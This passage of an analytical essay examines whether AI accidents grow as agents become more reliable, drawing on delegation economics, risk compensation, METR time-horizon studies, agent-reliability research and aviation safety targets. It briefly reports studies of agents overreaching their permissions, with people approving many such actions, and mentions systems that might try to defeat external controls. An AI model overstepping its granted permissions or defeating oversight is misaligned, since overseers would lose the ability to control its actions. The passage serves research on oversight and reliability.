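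Christiano and Dai also disagreed about what would be lost. Christiano described the problem as values changing over time in ways that people might not want. Dai thought this made the problem sound too easy, because if some values are correct in the way that some mathematical statements are true, a person's values could change exactly as they wished and still end up wrong. Calling such a case a mistake is awkward on any view, since a mistake is supposed to cause harm that people did not intend. After the change, the user may sincerely approve of the result, even if it would have counted as harm by their standards a year earlier.

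Part of this worry applies to current systems, since a chatbot can persuade someone of a false conclusion or be hard to stop using without being superhuman. The argument about technology advancing faster than moral progress applies only to much more powerful AI.

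## The view that the outcome depends on how much authority people hand over

A hospital can use a model to suggest diagnoses to its doctors, or it can let the same model prescribe drugs on its own. The model may be wrong equally often in both jobs, but in the second no doctor has a chance to catch the error before it reaches a patient. On this view, capability alone does little to determine how consequential mistakes are, because people still decide what the system may do.

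*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels of authority that people can hand to an agent, each defined by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for particular subtasks. At the fourth, the user is an approver, and the agent returns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk step or needs permission. At the fifth, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

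People can also grant different levels of authority for different actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing whose coding agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. The agents need approval to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because a stray edit there could change an agent's own permissions. A more capable model would have the same limits unless somebody relaxed them.

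### Markets and regulators as a brake

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will hand over serious authority slowly. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment, and think society can limit power as capability grows. Companies have a commercial reason to limit it, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Organisations also tend to try a system on minor work first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

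Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. They think safety helped cause these commercial outcomes, and that regulators' power to revoke licences keeps pressure on companies to be safe. But four companies is a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, has also been aggressive and is still in business. And according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, US regulators investigated Waymo in 2026 because its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo issued a recall to fix the software, but Austin officials reported more incidents after an earlier update.

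Markets discourage accidents only if whoever causes them bears the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety for as long as other people bore the consequences, and that regulation ended this competition. Their modern example of market failure is social media, where it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular feed. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They also leave out military AI, and accept that a very large company might do catastrophic damage before the market could punish it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* is less hopeful even about cars, warning that without enough regulation companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly.

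The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, doubts that adoption will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and they argue that such failures are why consequential uses of AI lag decades behind the research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group replies that a hospital has to buy and install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and concludes that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted.

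This is a good reason not to rely on institutions to control access. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still makes the decision, so the 76% measures use, and doctors could have handed over much less authority than that. The group also argues that external controls will stop working once AI is far more capable than people. That argument mainly concerns systems that try to defeat the controls, which a system making honest mistakes would not do.

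### What happened when cars became safer

Even careful people may take more risks when a technology becomes safer. The best-known research on this response, called risk compensation, concerns cars. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that safety rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who then drove more dangerously. As Robertson (1977) recounts in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

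Later studies mostly found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reports that most tests had found some compensation but used aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers behaved.

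The offset seems to be larger in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average. A 2010 study of NASCAR, described in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, found that mandatory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious driver injuries but increased accidents per race. A plausible explanation for the larger offset is that racing drivers gain much more from speed than commuters do.

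As Sheehan-Connor (2014) notes in *Do Behavioral Responses Offset Improved Vehicle Safety?*, these effects are hard to measure because safer cars may attract different drivers. If cautious people buy the safest cars, a comparison between cars will understate how much drivers offset the added safety by taking more risks.

Evidence from roads suggests that people offset part of a safety gain, but usually not all of it. AI could be different because users can expand its work much more. A commuter with better brakes may drive a little faster, but a company with a better agent can give it a thousand times as many decisions, including some it would never have delegated before. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) adds that people value getting where they are going quickly as well as safely. Delegation has similar benefits, so a model of it needs to count them as well as the harm.

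### A model of delegation

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Delegating a decision to an agent brings a benefit b, such as saved staff time. With probability p the agent gets the decision wrong, which costs the stake, s. Someone who knows these numbers and bears all the losses will delegate whenever

**ps ≤ b**

They will therefore delegate decisions with at most b/p at stake, so if the error rate falls tenfold, they can delegate decisions with ten times as much at stake.

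Suppose a company makes one million decisions a year, with stakes spread evenly from zero to $1 million, and saves $10 on each one it delegates to an AI agent. If the agent errs once in 100 decisions, the company delegates only the 1,000 decisions with stakes up to $1,000 and expects 10 errors. If the agent errs once in 1,000, the company delegates 10,000 decisions and still expects 10 errors.

| Error rate per decision | Largest stake delegated | Decisions delegated | Expected errors | Average loss per error | Expected harm | Net benefit |
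|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | 1 million | 10 | $500,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | 1 million | 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $9.5 million |

Until the company has delegated every decision, each tenfold fall in the error rate leaves the number of errors unchanged but makes the average error ten times as costly, so expected harm and net benefit both rise tenfold. With k decisions per dollar of stake, the company delegates kb/p decisions and expects kb errors, regardless of p. Expected harm and net benefit both equal kb²/2p. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the company has delegated everything, and further improvement reduces expected harm.

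More harm doesn't necessarily mean that anyone delegated foolishly. The company in the table is better off at every step, even though its accidents become far more expensive.

The result depends heavily on stakes being spread evenly, but most organisations make many more small decisions than large ones. If each tenfold range of stakes, such as $100 to $1,000 or $1,000 to $10,000, contained the same number of decisions, greater reliability would sharply reduce the number of errors and leave expected harm roughly constant. If large decisions were rarer than that, expected harm would fall.

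The table also leaves out the mistakes staff would make in any decisions they kept. If staff make mistakes too, the company should delegate everything as soon as the agent is no worse than they are, and any improvement in the agent after that reduces harm.

Harm can rise faster if larger decisions bring larger benefits. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the stake, so that 100 times the stake brings 10 times the benefit. A tenfold fall in the error rate then raises the largest stake people delegate a hundredfold, the number of errors tenfold, and both expected harm and net benefit a thousandfold. If the benefit is instead a fixed share of the stake, say 0.1%, people delegate either every decision or none. They delegate nothing to an agent that errs once in 900 decisions, but everything once the error rate falls to one in 1,000. At that point expected harm jumps from zero to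 $500 million, and it falls with every later improvement.

Delegation can also make people worse off overall if some of the losses fall on others. Suppose each decision again saves the company $10, but the company bears only a quarter of each loss. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it delegates decisions with stakes up to $40,000. It saves $400,000, but the errors cost $800,000, of which it pays $200,000. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, the company's profit rises from $200,000 to $2 million, while the net loss to everyone, including the company, grows from $400,000 to $4 million. With an even spread of stakes, greater reliability increases both the profit and the net loss whenever the company bears less than half of the losses and still has larger decisions left to delegate.

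Overconfidence has the same effect. A company that bears every loss but thinks its agent is four times as reliable as it really is will also delegate up to $40,000, and will lose $400,000 as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing and markets to prevent this.

### How much people delegate now

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code, and the service through which other companies use its models. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn on automatic approval for everything. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

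Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work between a human message and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems reasonable, but experienced users may also give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often. And people who use the product for months may differ from those who try it briefly, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

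Anthropic also examined nearly one million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from its wider service. About 80% seemed to come from agents with some safeguard, and 73% seemed to have some kind of human involvement. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, but a few serious errors can account for most of the harm. Anthropic's own model classified the calls and often could not distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easier to undo than in medicine or finance.

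People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. This doesn't prove that people supervise dangerous work less, because complex tasks aren't always more dangerous than simple ones, such as wiping a disk. Anthropic suggests that checking each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its evidence includes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas 99.9% of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, and people have good reason to supervise an agent on tasks it fails half the time. Anthropic also acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Its better evidence is that, between August and December 2025,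 Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Some data comes from outside Anthropic, though it covers the same product. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* (2026), from a company that sells software analytics, found that the median session lasted one minute and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of the shorter turns. Part of that difference arises because a minute of typing is a smaller share of a longer turn. Some of the long runs were also just waiting for automated tests to finish.

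Total use of coding agents is also growing. According to a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Exposure to their mistakes can therefore rise even if no existing user gives an agent more freedom.

Approval settings probably exaggerate how much control people keep. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that oversight varied with risk, task importance, trust and time pressure, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment, people approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them, depending on the setup. The highest rate came from people who had written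 their own rules in advance, but it isn't directly comparable with the others because these people saw prompts only for actions that their rules referred to them.

### Telling whether authority outruns reliability

People have given an AI agent more authority than its reliability justifies when the riskiest decisions they delegate to it cause greater losses than gains, counting losses to everyone. An average over all of the agent's work can hide this, because the gains from thousands of small decisions can outweigh the losses from a few large ones that a person should have made.

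A company could look for this effect by grouping an agent's decisions by how much was at stake, then recording how many it delegated in each group, how many went wrong and how much was lost. If the number of errors stays flat after an upgrade while the average loss rises, that would suggest that users are responding to the improvement by delegating bigger decisions, as in the model. If delegating the largest decisions also loses more than it saves, users are delegating too much. Giving the upgrade to a random half of teams first would separate its effect from differences between the people who choose to use it.

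There is some reason to worry that users will overestimate AI agents' reliability. In a post on their paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report testing agents built on 14 models released over 18 months. Accuracy improved substantially, but reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time and detecting wrong answers, improved only modestly. On one benchmark, most models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A user who gives an agent more authority because its average score rose could therefore give it too much. The researchers call their findings tentative and say that their choice of measures involved some judgement.

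*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers base oversight on the risk and reversibility of each action, and relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. For this to work, an agent's track record has to come from decisions comparable to those it will make with less oversight.

Public data can't yet settle the question. Anthropic's study of tool calls examines actions one at a time and doesn't measure the losses they cause. Incident reports do describe losses, but they leave out decisions that went well, and many incidents may never reach a regulator. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the European Union's reporting duty has important limitations and that similar incidents could go unreported. Until reporting is more complete, a rise in recorded incidents could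 mean either that AI is doing more harm or that companies are disclosing more of it.

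## Whether error rates fall as fast as tasks grow longer

One way to give an agent more authority is to give it longer jobs. Longer jobs can go wrong more often even when each step has become safer, as the comparison above between an early system and its successor showed.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the other steps, and a single failure ruins the job. Its chance of completing n steps is then r^n, and the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

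**n = ln(s) / ln(r)**

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has even odds of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the agent complete a task ten times as long with the same odds. This is why Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short questions can make progress look slower than it is.

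The formula gives shorter task lengths when the agent must succeed more than half the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the agent can complete only tasks of about 10 steps 99% of the time. To complete 693 steps 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 69,000 steps.

This assumes that the agent never repairs an error. An agent that makes an error in 1 step out of 100 but catches 90% of its errors in time to fix them does as well as one that makes an error in 1 step out of 1,000 and never checks. Checking afterwards doesn't help with a step that nobody can undo, such as a payment to the wrong account.

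### Whether one error leads to more

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long task when told exactly what to do. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

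The models also became less accurate at later steps. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just early errors carrying forward into later totals. It may have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own past errors in it.

To separate these, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. Larger models coped better with long conversations but were still vulnerable to past errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors "self-conditioning". They suggest it happens because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely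 to continue with more of them.

Earlier errors raised later error rates in models that answered directly, but not in the "thinking" models the researchers tested, which reason in writing before they answer. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Thinking also let models do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini about one in 540.

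Few real jobs are this uniform. They may have several correct approaches, and some steps are much harder than others. The measure also gives no credit for noticing an error and fixing it. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of real tasks by how long they take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. Each model makes about eight attempts per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is found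 the same way.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on a revised set of tasks and 109 days on the original set. The revision alone raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, so these estimates depend considerably on the choice of tasks.

Recent figures are also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of its limit. Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement by an 80% standard, though he doesn't dispute that Mythos solves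 nearly all of them by the 50% standard.

METR updated its time-horizon chart in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Earlier time horizons came from tasks that a computer could mark, so they may overstate how long a task an agent can complete when success is harder to check.

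### The half-life model

A 50% horizon would be more useful if it also indicated how often a model fails on shorter tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for this. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however far it has got. (The minutes are those a person would need.) If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

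**S(t) = 2^(−t/h)**

The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, because an agent that is 99% accurate on each step has about even odds of completing 69 steps without an error.

Ord's rule worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper. On METR's original tasks, it did much worse for two later models:

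| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

For Opus 4.5, the half-life model predicts a failure rate of about 6% on tasks that take a person 27 minutes. That is less than a third of the 20% predicted by METR's curve.

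In January 2026, Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task. For every model he tested, the best fit had a falling hazard. This convinced Ord, who withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). With a falling hazard, more of the failures come early, so success rates are lower on short tasks and higher on very long ones than a constant hazard would predict.

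Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but they differ at high success rates. If both types of curve pass exactly through METR's two estimates for Opus 4.5, METR's type gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds and the Weibull gives about 2.5 seconds. The half-life model gives about 4 minutes. All three figures are extrapolations. As Ord says, the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

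### Whether failure really becomes less likely during a task

A hazard rate that falls across many tasks doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The agent would succeed at about 49% of one-hour tasks and 46% of two-hour tasks. The hazard is constant in every task, but the agent would seem to become very reliable after the first hour because it has already failed nearly all of the hard tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

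Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't be used to distinguish these explanations but shows that repeated attempts can help. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the two short successes are harder, because the agent has to get through the early part, where the hazard is highest, twice.

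Zhao found no good evidence of a falling hazard in METR's repeated attempts. For the five leading models in the original data, succeeding at two short tasks was easier than succeeding at one long one, which suggests that the hazard rises. In the newer data, this result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated.

Zhao's method assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. Even if the result holds, errors might not be building up during a task. Difficulty for AI might just rise faster than the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to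 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### When delegated tasks lengthen too

Longer horizons reduce failures per task only if people don't lengthen the tasks to match. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and people give it 15-minute tasks. Under the half-life model, it fails at about 16% of them. A successor with a 16-hour horizon fails at about 1% of the same tasks, but if people give it four-hour tasks, it fails at about 16% again. Other curves give different percentages, but the failure rate still stays the same from one agent to the next if the curve keeps its shape and tasks lengthen in proportion to the horizon.

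The total amount of work matters too. Suppose people delegate 1,000 hours of work, measured in human time:

| 50% horizon | Length of each task | Tasks | Failed tasks | Hours of work in failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 min | 4,000 | 636 | 159 |
| 16 hours | 15 min | 4,000 | 43 | 11 |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 250 | 40 | 159 |

The better agent fails about 40 times with either task length. But when people use it for four-hour tasks, each failure affects 16 times as much work, and the total amount of affected work is no lower than with the old agent. Both sides of the wider debate could use these numbers, since failures have become much rarer and also much larger.

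It isn't clear how closely people follow this pattern. In the usage data described earlier, most sessions with coding agents last only minutes, which suggests that people delegate much shorter tasks than the horizons would allow. But those figures measure how long the agent ran, and an agent may do an hour of human work in a few minutes.

A failed task may also be harmless. In METR's tests, an agent fails if its program doesn't work, even if the only consequence in real life would be that somebody had to rewrite it. And a harmful mistake might go unnoticed in a task that the agent otherwise completed. Researchers who want to learn about harm have to record how agents fail as well as how often.

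### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to do this. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures of them:

| Dimension | Measures | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome when the agent repeats a task; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money | Low for outcomes in all models; agents chose similar actions but varied their order |
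| Robustness | Performance when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the user rewords the instructions | Close to the maximum for tool failures and formats; uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) | Calibration improved; discrimination improved on one benchmark and mostly worsened on the other |
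| Safety | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules; severity of any violations | Newest models broke fewer rules; most violations were of low or moderate severity |

The 14 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made tools fail on purpose.

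Reliability improved modestly overall, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. In their summary, Rabanser and colleagues report that outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. A later version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusion.

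#### Calibration and discrimination

The predictability results bear most directly on whether a helpful agent can be expected to ask before it makes a serious error. To measure calibration, the researchers asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. They grouped the answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of tasks the agent got right. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, and Claude models did especially well.

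But good calibration isn't enough to tell an agent when to ask for help. An agent that gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the 200 failures. Discrimination measures the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The agent in this example would score 50%, no better than chance. On GAIA, discrimination mostly got worse in newer models even as calibration improved.

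Calibration can improve without any gain in self-knowledge. An agent that always claims to be 95% sure is 35 percentage points too confident if it is right 60% of the time. If a new version is right 90% of the time and still always claims 95%, the gap falls to 5 points. This could explain some of the improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found.

The measurements also have problems. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, points out that the wording of a question can change the confidence a model reports. Errors in a benchmark can also make a model look overconfident, because it loses marks for correct answers. Calibration on the original τ-bench airline set improved markedly when the researchers left out the 24 of its 50 tasks that contained errors.

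#### How well the claim holds up

The claim that reliability lags accuracy depends a good deal on how the researchers built the overall score. It gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers sensibly left out safety, because an average could hide a few terrible failures, but as a result the score doesn't reflect the lower rate of rule-breaking in the newest models. That lower rate may be the study's most relevant result on accidents, and it favours the optimists. The evidence for it is limited, though, because another language model judged the violations and their severity.

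The consistency measure also gives no credit for some real improvements and penalizes others. With five attempts per task, the paper's formula gives an agent the same score for succeeding four times as for succeeding once, because the score depends only on whether the five outcomes were identical. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times out of five would therefore lose points for consistency. This is fair if the aim is to measure predictability separately from success, but most users would prefer the improved agent.

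The robustness measures have a different limitation. Most models already handle tool failures and changed formats so well that they have little room to improve on those tests, which limits how much the overall score can rise.

Comparing how fast two scores improve is also hard when they measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if reliability kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They accept that an agent that was accurate enough would no longer need a separate measure of reliability, but they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

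The study gives good reason to believe that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make agents consistent or good at recognising their own errors. Its evidence that agents are becoming more accurate without becoming safer is much weaker. It also can't show how reliability changes as tasks get longer, because it used only two benchmarks and one way of running the agents on each.

### Measuring error rates at different lengths

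A better test would use the same kinds of work at several lengths. Zhao suggests stopping tasks at different points, so an agent might do the first 15 minutes of a job, the first hour or the whole four hours. Each new model would attempt every length many times. The researchers would record each error, whether the agent noticed and repaired it, and how much harm the error would have done outside the test. They could also insert errors, as Sinha and colleagues did, to see whether the agent recovered or made further errors.

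Measuring the rate of rare mistakes would take many attempts. An agent that makes a harmful mistake in 1 task out of 1,000 would make only about three in 3,000 attempts. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing his curve from METR's on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks.

Researchers would then need to know how long a human would take to do the tasks that people actually delegate, both before and after each new model is released. Suppose harmful mistakes per hour of work fall to a quarter of their old rate. If the typical task becomes three times as long, harmful mistakes per task fall by about a quarter, but if it becomes eight times as long, they roughly double.

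## How reliable a high-stakes system must be and whether testing can show it

How rare mistakes need to be depends on how much each one costs. Suppose a company will tolerate an expected loss of $100,000 a year from an agent that makes one million decisions. If a mistake costs $100, the agent can make one in every 1,000 decisions. If a mistake costs $10,000, it can make only one in every 100,000. Rearranging the earlier formula for expected harm gives the highest acceptable error rate per decision, with H for the tolerable expected loss, N for exposure and s for average severity:

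**p = H / (N × s)**

If errors become a hundred times as severe, the error rate must therefore fall by a factor of 100, and by a further factor of 10 if the system also makes ten times as many decisions.

### Targets in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators set targets in a similar way. Under European rules, as the training company Sofema Aviation (2024) summarises them, major failures may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours ("remote"), hazardous ones once in 10 million ("extremely remote") and catastrophic ones once in a billion ("extremely improbable"). Failures must therefore be a hundred times rarer at each step up in severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, also sets the target for catastrophic failures at one per billion flight hours.

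That target applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the overall aim as less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a given system over 30 years. They note that the requirement excluded software faults.

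Many other industries use IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems with four safety integrity levels (SILs). Summaries often give different figures for the top level because the standard measures failure in two ways. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that one table covers systems that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, and gives the chance of failure each time they are needed. Another covers systems that work continuously and gives dangerous failures per hour. Engineers usually quote SIL 4, the top level, as one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, or one dangerous failure in 100 million to 1 billion hours. Each lower level allows ten times as many failures.

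Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but they don't say whether that is per use or per hour. If it is per use, a shutdown system needed once a year would fail about once in 100,000 years. If it is per hour, a controller that runs all the time would fail about once every 11 years.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After a clean record, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the solution of

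(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is

**p ≈ 3/n**

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a harmful mistake, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1 in 1,000 tasks. Showing at the same confidence level that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines running in parallel.

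A system that only just meets its target will probably fail this test. If it fails once per billion hours on average, it has a 5% chance of running for three billion hours with no failures, while a system ten times better has a 74% chance. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive.

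Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles of driving would be enough to test for injuries. A developer could therefore have good evidence about ordinary crashes and almost none about fatal ones. Kalra and Paddock point out that safer cars are harder to assess because they have fewer failures to count. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that nobody may be able to measure driverless cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

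### The limits of testing software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that is allowed at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce even one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

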